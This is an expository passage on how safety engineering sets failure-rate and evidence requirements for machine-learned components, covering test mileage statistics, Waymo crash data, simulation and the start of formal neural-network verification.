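# Predictability and interpretability requirements for AI in safety-critical systems

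## What safety engineering asks of a component, and why trained models fall short

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment. Examples include aircraft flight controls, car brakes, radiation therapy machines and railway signals. Before such a system goes into service, its maker usually has to show a regulator or an assessor how it will behave and how often it will fail. Engineers have become very good at this. According to *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a US National Academies committee, the fatality risk on commercial jets in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who took one flight every day would fly for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

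Many newer systems contain a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that engineers wrote. Examples include pedestrian detectors in cars and programs that look for tumours in scans. Such components do things that nobody knows how to program by hand, but their makers find it much harder to produce the evidence that approval has always depended on. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, counts this difficulty among the hardest obstacles to their wider use.

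Discussions of what to require focus mainly on two properties, predictability and interpretability. Predictability is how well people can describe a system's behaviour before it is used, including how often and under which conditions it fails. Interpretability is how well a person can understand how a model gets from its input to its output. Understanding a model is different from knowing when it will fail, but people often ask for both without distinguishing them. Much of the disagreement about learned components depends on this distinction.

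### How engineers justify a conventional component

Safety engineering starts with hazards, the ways in which a system could do harm, such as a car not braking for a person ahead. For each hazard, engineers estimate how often harm would follow and how severe it would be, and combine the two into a measure of risk. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, uses the standard definition of safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. Under this definition, safety depends on how much risk is tolerable, which somebody has to decide. The tolerable risk varies with context, so the same aircraft can have one tolerable risk in airline service and another in military use.

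A safety function's integrity level depends on how much risk it has to remove. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SIL 1 to SIL 4). The National Academies give traffic lights as a possible example of SIL 1 and fly-by-wire flight controls as an example of SIL 4. Higher levels require more redundancy, more testing and stricter design rules. Each level also sets a limit on dangerous failures. For a function that acts less than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, the limit is a probability of failure per demand. Pepperl+Fuchs, a manufacturer of industrial sensors, summarises the SIL 4 limit as at most one dangerous failure per 10,000 demands. For a function that works continuously, the limit is on dangerous failures per hour.

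The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator's guidance on airliner systems, sets the acceptable probability of a failure according to its severity.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Acceptable average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
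| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

Besides meeting the numerical targets, designers must assume that any single element can fail, however improbable that is, and show that no such failure would be catastrophic. The FAA presents the targets as a supplement to engineering judgement, and a design that meets them may still need more evidence of safety.

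Engineers derive written requirements from the hazards and break them down into requirements for ever smaller parts. "The car shall stop for an obstacle" might become, for the brake controller, "apply full pressure within 100 milliseconds of a stop command". A programmer writes code to meet that requirement, a tester writes a test for it, and a record links the requirement, code and test. This traceability lets an assessor find the test for any requirement, or the requirement behind any piece of code. Engineers draw the process as a V, with requirements running down the left side and tests running up the right. Verification checks that the system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification meets the real need. The evidence goes into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

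This scheme has already survived one change of technology. Until the 1980s, safety logic ran on electromechanical relays. When programmable controllers arrived, as Lundteigen recounts, engineers objected that software was less transparent, harder to verify, and liable to hide faults until some rare condition triggered them. Industry responded with better methods and, in 1998, with IEC 61508. Those objections were much like the current ones to neural networks, but their history gives only limited reason to expect the current ones to be resolved the same way, because conventional software, unlike a neural network, has a written specification to check it against.

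### Training examples in place of a specification

Nobody can write down, in terms of pixels, what makes an image contain a car. So developers collect images, people draw a box around each car and label it, and a training algorithm adjusts the millions or billions of numbers inside a neural network until the network makes few errors on those images. The National Academies conclude that the training examples are, in effect, the component's specification.

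A training dataset is a poor specification by the standards of the V-model. It can never be complete, because no team can collect every possible image. Engineers have to assume that the model behaves smoothly between examples, so that an input between two known cases gets an answer between theirs. Neural networks can break this assumption badly. In a well-known demonstration, a change too slight for the eye to notice led AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, to label a school bus as an ostrich. The specification can also contain mistakes that are in the data rather than in any written requirement, such as a missing bounding box or a wrong label.

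Trained models fall short most on traceability. No particular number in the network implements "recognise a person in a wheelchair", so an inspector cannot read through the network and notice that the case is missing. Verification has to rely on testing, but the test images, like the training images, are only a sample. If the people who gathered the training data never thought of wheelchairs, they will probably not think of them when they gather the test data either. The committee therefore wants a separate team to set its own data requirements for the tests.

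### What predictability and interpretability are not

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) compares six hypothetical self-driving systems with the same average performance, 62.5%. System A does worse on more winding roads, and system B does worse in thicker fog. The two conditions together predict the performance of C and D well. The failures of E and F follow no simple pattern, if they follow one at all. A passenger would prefer A or B, because they could check the route or the fog and know when not to travel. Average performance does not capture this difference, since it is the same for all six.

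The paper's proposal is to build a second model that forecasts, from the conditions, whether the first will succeed. The forecaster need not represent the first model's inner workings, so predictability does not in principle require interpretability. (The forecaster itself learns from past cases, however, and will be least trustworthy where conditions are new.)

Determinism, which can be confused with predictability, means that the same input always produces the same output. In *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, Carchidi (2026) treats this consistency as one half of guaranteed performance and accuracy as the other. A detector whose parameters stay fixed after training is normally deterministic, but this helps little because a moving camera almost never produces the same image twice. In 2018 an autonomous Uber car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road at night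 in Tempe, Arizona. According to the National Academies, the perception system switched between the labels "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object", and the car began to brake too late. A fixed network could switch labels in the same way every time an engineer replayed the recording, without anyone having foreseen the failure.

Reliability is the extent to which a system works without failing. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022), a study of expert opinion on autonomous systems, distinguishes it from predictability because a failure can itself be predictable. A detector that always fails in fog, for example, is unreliable there but predictable. The *Survey of Trustworthy AI* (2023) reserves "reliability" for consistent performance under known, standard conditions and uses "robustness" for continued function under a wide range of conditions,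 including unexpected ones. Transparency means disclosing what data the developers used, how they tested the system and what they found. A company can publish every parameter of its network without helping readers understand how the network recognises a pedestrian.

An interpretable component can still be wrong. A pedestrian detector might consist of one readable rule: an upright object moving at walking pace on a marked crossing is a pedestrian. This rule misses people who cross elsewhere. A reviewer can spot that fault by reading the rule, before anyone is hurt, but can't work out the failure rate from the rule alone. The rate depends on how many people cross away from the markings, which has to be observed on real streets.

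### 97.0 percent and one in a billion

According to the National Academies, the best computer vision algorithm correctly classifies 97.0 percent of the images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. A safety-critical system commonly has to keep its error rate to 10⁻⁹, which corresponds to 99.9999999 percent accuracy. The Academies conclude that existing machine-learning methods cannot close this gap on their own.

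Taken literally, the comparison does not work, because the two figures measure different things. *EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019) reports the 97.0 percent as a score for five guesses, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's top five. With a single guess, the same network scored 84.3 percent. The network was also six years old when the committee called it today's best. The committee's summary gives no unit for the 10⁻⁹. In the FAA guidance, it is a probability per flight hour and applies only to catastrophic failures. ImageNet scores count errors per image and give every mistake the same weight, even a confusion between two breeds of dog.

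To get from one quantity to the other takes two more numbers. If a system processes n images an hour, errs on a fraction p of them, and a fraction d of those errors ends in a dangerous failure, then

failures per hour = n × p × d.

A camera that delivers ten images a second gives an n of 36,000. With p at 3 percent, the detector makes 1,080 errors an hour. To bring the result down to 10⁻⁹, the rest of the car would have to make all but about one in a trillion of them harmless. If the detector improved to one error in a million images, the rest of the car would still have to make all but one in 36 million errors harmless. These figures are illustrative, and the formula is crude, because a detector that misses a cyclist in one image will often miss the same cyclist in the next. The exact size of the gap therefore means very little, but the gap certainly exists, and no likely gain in accuracy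 would close it.

The remaining option is to design the whole system to tolerate the component's errors, for instance by adding radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to the camera. If three sensing channels each failed once in a thousand hours, and their failures were independent, all three would fail in the same hour once in a billion hours. But the failures may not be independent, because heavy snow can degrade all three channels. The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent.

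### Two yardsticks for "safe enough"

A target such as 10⁻⁹ is an absolute yardstick: the system must fail no more often than a stated rate, whatever the alternative. The other yardstick is a competent human doing the same job. The two can disagree about the same system. Suppose that competent drivers cause a serious crash once in a million hours and an automated car does so once in five million. The car beats the drivers by a factor of five and misses 10⁻⁹ by a factor of 200. The disagreement can also run the other way. If a hospital requires a scan reader to find 90 percent of tumours, a program that finds 92 percent passes, yet it would be a step backwards in a department whose radiologists find 95 percent. (All of these numbers are invented.)

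The case for judging a system against human performance is strongest where people already do the job imperfectly. Rejecting a system that drives more safely than people do, for example, leads to more deaths. But the comparison is harder to make than it looks, because the result depends on the test conditions. The National Academies describe a racing drone, trained by trial and error, that beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, the human champions won easily.

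An average failure rate per mile can also hide failures that happen at the same time. Carchidi reports that during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, a number of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights on because the traffic signals were out, and the company halted operations for the day. Cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake in the same hour, whereas human drivers make mistakes more or less independently.

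### Distribution shift, shortcuts and the operational design domain

The drone failed because of distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. The National Academies distinguish three causes. First, the training data may leave out conditions that occur in use. For example, a detector trained on clear pictures of stop signs will have trouble with signs in harsh weather. Second, developers may have trained the model on simulations, often because real examples of dangerous events are scarce, and the simulations may differ from real roads. Third, the mix of cases may change. This is common in medicine, where a model trained at a university hospital may be used at one that treats mostly veterans or people from rural areas.

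A trained model's overall error rate depends on the mix of cases it is used on, because training tends to favour common cases at the expense of rare ones. Suppose a program that reads medical scans errs on 1 percent of common cases and 20 percent of rare ones. Its overall error rate is just under 2 percent where rare cases make up 5 percent of patients, but 8.6 percent in a hospital where they make up 40 percent. A certificate that states an error rate without describing the patient population is therefore incomplete.

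A model can make things worse by learning a shortcut, as when one system for telling bears from dogs treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. A program that reads lung scans could go wrong in the same way if most of the sick patients in its training data came from a single hospital, because the traces left by that hospital's scanner would predict disease nearly as well as the lungs do. Ordinary tests miss this kind of fault because test scans from the same source carry the same traces, so the program scores very well until it is used at another hospital. Engineers can look for shortcuts by altering the background and checking whether the answer changes.

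The usual defence is to restrict use to an operational design domain, the stated conditions (roads, weather, patients, equipment) under which the makers intend the system to work. A car might drive itself only on motorways, by day and in good weather. This restriction makes a claim about failure rates meaningful, but two problems remain. First, the training data may not cover everything that can happen within the stated conditions. A lorry can overturn on a dry motorway in daylight, for example, but the training data may contain no images of this. Second, the car must detect when it is leaving its domain, and if it uses a camera and a learned classifier to check for fog, that check will also have an error rate.

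### Four missing qualities

The National Academies build part of their research agenda around four qualities that learned components need and mostly lack. One is a calibrated estimate of uncertainty for each input, so that answers given with 99 percent confidence are right 99 percent of the time. A car can then slow down and look more closely at an object it cannot identify. Calibration has the weakness just described, since it may not hold outside the mix of cases on which engineers measured it.

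A component should also detect inputs outside its competence, such as an X-ray showing a disease absent from the training data. This is hard because networks tend to represent only the features their training task required. If a new kind of object differs from a familiar one only in other features, the network may represent both the same way and raise no alarm. Engineers also cannot properly test such an alarm in advance, because they would need a representative sample of things nobody has encountered yet.

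The committee uses robustness in a narrower sense, to mean accuracy under a known range of disturbances. Progress has been slow against deliberate disturbances. The National Academies found that accuracy under attack was not much above 70 percent on RobustBench, a public benchmark of resistance to attacks on images.

The committee's remaining item is traceability, the ability to follow an error back to the training data responsible or to a departure from the operational domain. It is the only one of the four that requires something like interpretability. With calibrated confidence, a working alarm for unfamiliar inputs and good resistance to disturbance, an engineer could know fairly well when a detector will fail without knowing how it recognises a pedestrian. After a crash, however, the cause of the error matters, because somebody has to decide whether to collect more data, narrow the domain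 or withdraw the component.

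## Estimating a failure rate from tests and operating experience

The most direct evidence of a low failure rate is a long period of operation without a failure. Collecting this evidence does not require understanding how the component works, so the method applies to a neural network as well as to a brake. But a rare failure will usually not occur during a short test, even if it is less rare than the maker hopes, and a test long enough to establish the rate is often impractical.

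### The rule of three

Suppose a car has a constant probability λ of a fatal crash in each mile, whatever happened in the miles before. The probability that it drives n miles without one is (1 − λ)ⁿ, which for a small λ is very nearly e^(−λn). The upper limit on the rate is the value of λ at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/n.

After n miles without an event, the 95 percent upper limit on the event rate is therefore about 3/n. The limit rises to about 4.7/n after one event, 6.3/n after two and 7.8/n after three. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that if the true rate were above the limit, so few events would occur at most 5 percent of the time. Readers can easily mistake the 95 percent for the probability that the car is safe.

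For the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the rule requires 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would need 342 years. Road deaths are more frequent. NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, so a car would have to drive about 273 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse than average. The newest estimates change this distance only a little. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) projects a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would require 303 million miles. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* estimates 1.12 for the half-year, which would require 268 million. Showing that a car is five times as safe as average would require five times the distance.

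Under this rule, far fewer tests are needed when a higher failure rate is acceptable. If a program that reads scans finds the tumour in 300 representative scans in a row, its miss rate is probably below 1 percent, which is why clinical trials of such programs can be a manageable size.

### The limits of testing in 1993

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test flight software against a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A single copy that just met the requirement would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

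One approach was to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to under 0.1 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued perfectly, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

The other approach was to test faster than real time, which works for slow systems. If a program handles one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time drops to 1.3 years. Flight controls read ten or more inputs a second, so this approach saves no time for them or for a camera in a car. A scan reader is closer to the slow program, but somebody has to establish the right answer for every test scan.

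Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, which starts from an assessor's prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. For an assessor who starts with no knowledge at all, the probability that a system with n failure-free hours behind it will run for another t hours is

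n / (n + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one. It has a 95 percent chance of running only about another 53. Prior belief in the system's reliability can improve these odds, but the result then depends mostly on that belief. In one of the paper's examples, an assessor who wants to finish a 1,000-hour test with an estimated median time to failure of a million hours must already believe in that median before the test begins.

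Data on debugging show diminishing returns from longer testing. In one command and control system, a nearly twelvefold increase in total test time improved the mean time to failure less than fourfold. Frequent bugs show up early, leaving many rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

### How far a driverless car would have to drive

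Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied the same statistics to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Their estimate of the test miles needed depends on what the testing must demonstrate and which events the testers count.

| What the test has to show, at 95 percent confidence | Deaths (human rate 1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
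|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, if no event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20 percent below the human one (80 percent chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row uses the rule of three. The second is based on the random error in a count of x events, which is about √x. Reducing that error to 20 percent with 95 percent confidence requires (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. A hundred cars driving non-stop at 25 miles an hour would need about 12 years to cover the shortest distance in the deaths column and 500 years to cover the longest. The distance in the third row depends heavily on the size of the improvement. If the car were only 5 percent better than people,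 the 11 billion miles would become 215 billion, while a large improvement could be detected much sooner.

In a December 2025 exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones, who works on evidence in software engineering, called RAND's 400-year figure for a fleet of 100 cars silly. He calculated that 100,000 cars driven an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that the RAND calculation concerns what anyone can know before letting cars onto the road in large numbers. Jones's arithmetic is right, but his test would expose the public to 100,000 cars before anyone knew how safe they were.

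Strigini's reservation was that the RAND calculation treats the miles driven as the only evidence, whereas no company sends out a car without design reviews, track tests and simulations. His group's method, conservative Bayesian inference, lets the assessor state only part of a belief, such as "I am 80 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand", and then uses the most pessimistic prior distribution consistent with it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that high prior confidence could bring the required mileage down to a feasible level. But the method can also increase the mileage. In one comparison in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), where the cars had already had 43 fatal accidents, it required 10 to 20 times as many miles as the alternatives. Prior confidence is also hard to justify for a learned component,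 which lacks the traceable requirements and code that usually support it.

### The driving record so far

Ten years after the RAND calculation, the robotaxi operator Waymo has nearly driven the shortest distance that RAND calculated for deaths. Waymo (2026) announced in September that its cars had covered 270 million miles. Its safety data page lists 271.3 million miles through June 2026 with nobody in the driver's seat, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against a human benchmark of 3.77, a reduction of 82 percent. That is about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024.

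The reduction in injury crashes varies by crash type. Waymo's cars had 15 at intersections, compared with an expected 404, and 88 front-to-rear crashes, compared with an expected 169. The front-to-rear reduction is much smaller, probably because a car can avoid hitting the vehicle ahead but can do little to avoid being hit from behind. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault.

The best outside check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. It compares Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, up to the end of 2024, with 222 billion human-driven miles on surface streets in the same urban areas.

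| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | All crashes per million miles, Waymo / human | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo / human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 1.10 / 4.63 | 0.25 / 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 1.56 / 2.40 | 0.31 / 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 1.16 / 4.01 | 0.39 / 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.6 | 3.60 / 3.48 | 0 / 1.42 |
| All | 50.0 | 1.28 / 4.06 | 0.28 / 1.49 |

The overall crash rate is 68 percent below the human rate, with a statistical uncertainty range of about 60 to 75 percent below. The Austin figure is based on only two crashes, so the true rate there could have been anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles. The figure is therefore almost no evidence of whether Austin's rate was above or below the human one.

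San Francisco's smaller advantage, 35 percent, needs more explanation. Streetsblog (2026), a news site on transport, suggests that inconsistent police reporting may be responsible, and the table supports this. For injury crashes, Waymo's advantage in San Francisco is 76 percent, close to that elsewhere. The odd figure is the human rate for crashes without injury, which is about half that of Los Angeles and a third of that of Phoenix. San Francisco's drivers may be more careful than everyone else's, but it seems likelier that many of their minor crashes never reach the police files. (Arizona also sets a lower damage threshold for reports, $300 against California's $1,000.)

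### How the human benchmark is built

Until June 2025, driverless car companies had to report even trivial contacts to NHTSA, which has since set a damage threshold closer to the one for police reports. Human drivers leave about a third of injury crashes and well over half of property-damage crashes unreported. Comparing reported crash rates directly would therefore make driverless cars look far worse than they are. The two studies correct for this in different ways.

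Waymo calculates the human crash rate from state police records and traffic counts for the counties where it operates, including only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It then raises the human injury rate to account for the 32 percent of injury crashes that go unreported, and weights the result toward the streets where its cars drive most. It counts crashed vehicles per mile for both Waymo and human drivers, because the average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles. Comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with human crashes would make Waymo's crash rate look nearly twice as high, relative to the human rate, as it is.

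Teoh and colleagues left the human figures unchanged and reduced Waymo's. They read the narrative of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors and belonged to a well-known company. Across all the companies in the federal data, they judged only 22 percent of 736 incidents reportable or possibly reportable. These judgements are subjective, but they counted every possibly reportable incident against the driverless cars, and police were involved more often in the incidents they marked as reportable.

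The two methods can produce very different benchmarks. For San Francisco, Waymo estimates a human injury rate of 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Geography probably explains much of the rest, since Teoh and colleagues included Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo gives most weight to the dense streets where its cars mostly drive. Waymo's choice is better for estimating what a human driver would have done on the same trips, but it relies on a model of how risk varies between streets. The main result does not require an exact benchmark. Without the correction for underreporting, Waymo's overall reduction would fall from 82 to about 74 percent, and the benchmark would have to be more than five times too high for the advantage to disappear.

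Other criticisms concern the choice of comparison. Streetsblog calls the human driver far too low a bar, and Teoh and colleagues agree that outperforming the average driver does not make a car "safe", because that average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. A benchmark of sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but nobody records how many miles such people drive. The newness of Waymo's cars seems to make little difference. A study of insurance claims that Waymo cites found bodily injury claims 92 percent lower than for all vehicles and 90 percent lower than for recent models.

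Empty cars matter somewhat more, because they lower the injury rate even if the driving is no better. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside. Waymo answers most of this objection by pointing out that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes with an inflated airbag are also down by 82 percent.

The largest gap is that only some companies publish data. The United States has no national requirement to report driverless miles, and Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports the IIHS's complaint that the country's patchwork of safety data makes accurate comparison difficult. Teoh and colleagues could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because it publishes its mileage, and they warn that the results may not hold for other companies.

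### What the mileage establishes about deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles. By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is 6 per 100 million miles. The human drivers in their study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. (This rate is higher than NHTSA's 1.10 mainly because it counts vehicles involved rather than people killed, and covers only surface streets in cities.) A fleet with the same rate as those drivers would be expected to have about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, and would have none about a third of the time, so Waymo's record is only weak evidence that its rate is lower than theirs.

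With 271 million miles, the same human rate gives about six expected fatal crashes, which is enough to start drawing conclusions. Waymo publishes no separate count of deaths, on the grounds that it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Its figures do allow a rough bound. Deaths fall within its category of "serious injury or worse", where it reports a 95 percent reduction, or 55 fewer crashes. That works out at about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. If the category is complete, at most three of Waymo's crashes were fatal. (It may not be complete, because Waymo leaves a case as "unknown" until it obtains the police report.)

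| Fatal crashes in 271 million miles | 95 percent upper limit per 100 million miles | Below the human 2.2? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1.7 | Yes |
| 2 | 2.3 | No |
| 3 | 2.9 | No |

So the mileage could show that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers only if the cars have been involved in at most one. This is approximate, since the 2.2 comes from a different mix of cities and years. The mileage is far too low to measure the death rate itself, which would take dozens of deaths.

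The drop in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, because the two usually have the same causes, and Waymo's cars do not speed and have no driver who could be drunk or distracted by a phone. But this assumes that deaths remain a similar share of serious crashes. A driverless car could have a fault that human drivers don't have, one that rarely hurts anyone but is fatal when it does, and a low injury rate would not reveal it.

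### Simulation, scenario tests and rare events

Almost all of a car's miles are uneventful, so most of a road test yields no information about dangerous failures. Scenario testing skips the uneventful part. Engineers list the situations in which harm could occur, estimate from traffic data how often each arises, and measure how often the car fails in it:

failures per mile = (encounters per mile) × (probability of failure per encounter), added up over all the scenarios.

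Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once every 100,000 miles, and that the car kills the pedestrian in one of every 1,000 such encounters. That is one death per 100 million miles, close to the present US rate. Observing 100 of these deaths on the road would take ten billion miles of driving. A simulator running only the encounters would need 100,000 of them, at perhaps ten seconds each, which is less than 280 hours of simulated driving.

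Importance sampling, which simulates rare events more often than they occur, reduces the work further. If nearly all the collisions come from the 1 percent of encounters in which the pedestrian is both very close and moving fast, engineers can make these half of the simulated encounters. To correct for this, they count each collision in them as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a collision. The estimate stays correct on average, and 2,000 runs give about as many collisions as 100,000 did before.

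The encounter rate still has to come from real roads, and if it is wrong by a factor of two, the estimated failure rate is too. A scenario that nobody listed contributes nothing to the total, so the estimate is too low, and its error bar does not reflect the omission. The wheelchair problem in the training data was the same kind of omission. Road miles retain one advantage here, because they include whatever is on the road, whether or not anyone listed it.

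Waymo has used simulation alongside driving from early on. When Waymo (2023) reported its first million driverless miles, it also cited collision-avoidance tests and reconstructions of fatal crashes. For the reconstructions, its engineers took fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the Waymo software in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about crashes that people cause, but it can't reveal crashes that only a computer would cause, because the reconstructions all start from crashes between human drivers.

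### What makes a simulator credible

Fast computers have removed one of the obstacles of 1993. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that engineers can now simulate very long tests, but must then question whether the test equipment is accurate and whether the "oracle", the part that decides if each answer was right, is correct. If a simulator gets one encounter in 100 wrong, it cannot establish that the car fails in only one in 1,000, however many runs it completes.

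Engineers have reason to trust a simulator when its predictions match real measurements. They can perform the same emergency stop on a test track and in simulation and compare the stopping distances. They can show the detector real and simulated pictures of the same scene and check that it misses the same pedestrians in both. This check is especially important for a learned component, because simulated images are a form of distribution shift. Engineers can also simulate a million ordinary miles and compare the number of hard stops and minor bumps with the fleet's records. Agreement on frequent events makes the predictions about rare events more believable, but the predictions about rare events are still extrapolations.

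The simulated behaviour of other road users is harder to check. If the simulator replays a recording and the simulated car brakes earlier than the original did, the driver behind does not react and runs into it. For the drivers to react, somebody has to model their behaviour, which is least predictable just before a crash. The UN rules on automated driving, covered later, make the credibility of such tests part of approval. Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation and scenario tests to supplement test driving, but they expected some uncertainty about safety to remain until the cars were in public use.

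### Software updates and new cities

All of these calculations assume that neither the car nor its surroundings change. Strigini concedes that this assumption is normally wrong but defends the calculation as a best case, because if the miles driven are too few to support a claim when all of them count, they are certainly too few when only some do.

A software update weakens the evidence from earlier tests and operation because it can introduce new faults. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the system for a long time afterwards. With conventional code, engineers can trace which functions a change affects. Retraining a neural network may alter millions of its parameters, so a network retrained to recognise scooters could get worse at recognising wheelchairs.

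*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) recounts a 1997 result that, after a fix, it is more cautious to keep the old record, including the failure, and assume the fix changed nothing than to discard the record and start again from zero. Suppose a fleet has a fatal crash after 50 million miles, receives a fix and drives another 250 million miles without another fatal crash. The full record gives an upper limit of 1.6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, while starting again gives 1.2 because it leaves out the crash. If the crash comes late in the record, starting again can give the higher limit. Neither calculation accounts for the possibility that the fix makes the cars worse.

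Waymo's figures pool all its software releases. The company argues that splitting the miles by release would leave too few for firm conclusions, that recent releases dominate the total, and that it assesses each new release separately in its safety case. It is right that splitting would leave too few miles, but pooling can hide a bad release. If one version drove five million miles at twice the usual injury rate, it would add three or four crashes to a total of 183. A release would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious injury for its own record to show that it causes fewer of them than human drivers do. For fatal crashes, it would need about 136 million miles, which would take eight months at four million miles a week, and the company would probably have replaced it by then.

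A new city raises a similar problem. Waymo's cars have had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta so far, which Waymo's page lists as a 100 percent reduction. But they have driven only 8.6 million miles there, and human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance. The upper limit on the cars' crash rate is 0.35 per million miles, above the human benchmark of 0.22, so the Atlanta data do not yet show that the cars are as safe as human drivers. It is reasonable to believe that they are, but only because of the data from Phoenix and San Francisco.

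How much those other cities should count is a matter of judgement. Industry has long faced this question, and *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) discusses products that move to an environment other than the one they were built for. According to *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), assessors often either reuse the old evidence in full or discard it. The paper proposes weighting it instead. In simplified form, if a mile in Phoenix counts as a quarter of a mile in the new city, then 100 million clean miles in Phoenix and 10 million in the new city count as 35 million. The weight should depend on how much the cities differ in ways that affect the car, and for some differences it should be close to zero. None of Waymo's five cities gets appreciable snow, so the 271 million miles driven there provide almost no evidence about driving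 in snow.

A practical response is to expand in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a scheme called confidence bootstrapping, in which the operator starts with a small fleet and modest confidence in its safety, then adds cars as safe miles accumulate. This exposes few people to the risk while it is least certain. Waymo's growth in Phoenix roughly followed this pattern, from 74,000 driverless miles in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024. The scheme works only while the evidence grows faster than the fleet's exposure to new conditions, so the operator should return to a smaller fleet after a major retraining or when the cars first face a snowy winter.

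## Proving properties of a neural network

A road test or a simulation tries one input at a time, so a component can pass millions of tests and still fail on an input that nobody tried. A formal proof covers every input in a chosen set, including inputs that would almost never appear in a test, but it requires an exact mathematical statement of what the network must do.

### What a proof states

Engineers choose a set of inputs X and a set of acceptable outputs Y. For a network f, the claim to prove is

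for every x in X, f(x) is in Y.

A verifier is a program that tries to determine whether every input in a set X produces an output in a set Y. For a network that advises aircraft, X could be every encounter in which another aircraft is close and directly ahead, and Y every output that recommends a turn. The claim is either true or false because a trained network with fixed parameters is a long formula. The verifier finds a proof, finds a counterexample (an input in X whose output lies outside Y), or runs out of time.

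*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it confirms every true property. Soundness matters more for safety because an unsound verifier may certify a dangerous network, whereas an incomplete one leaves some properties undecided.

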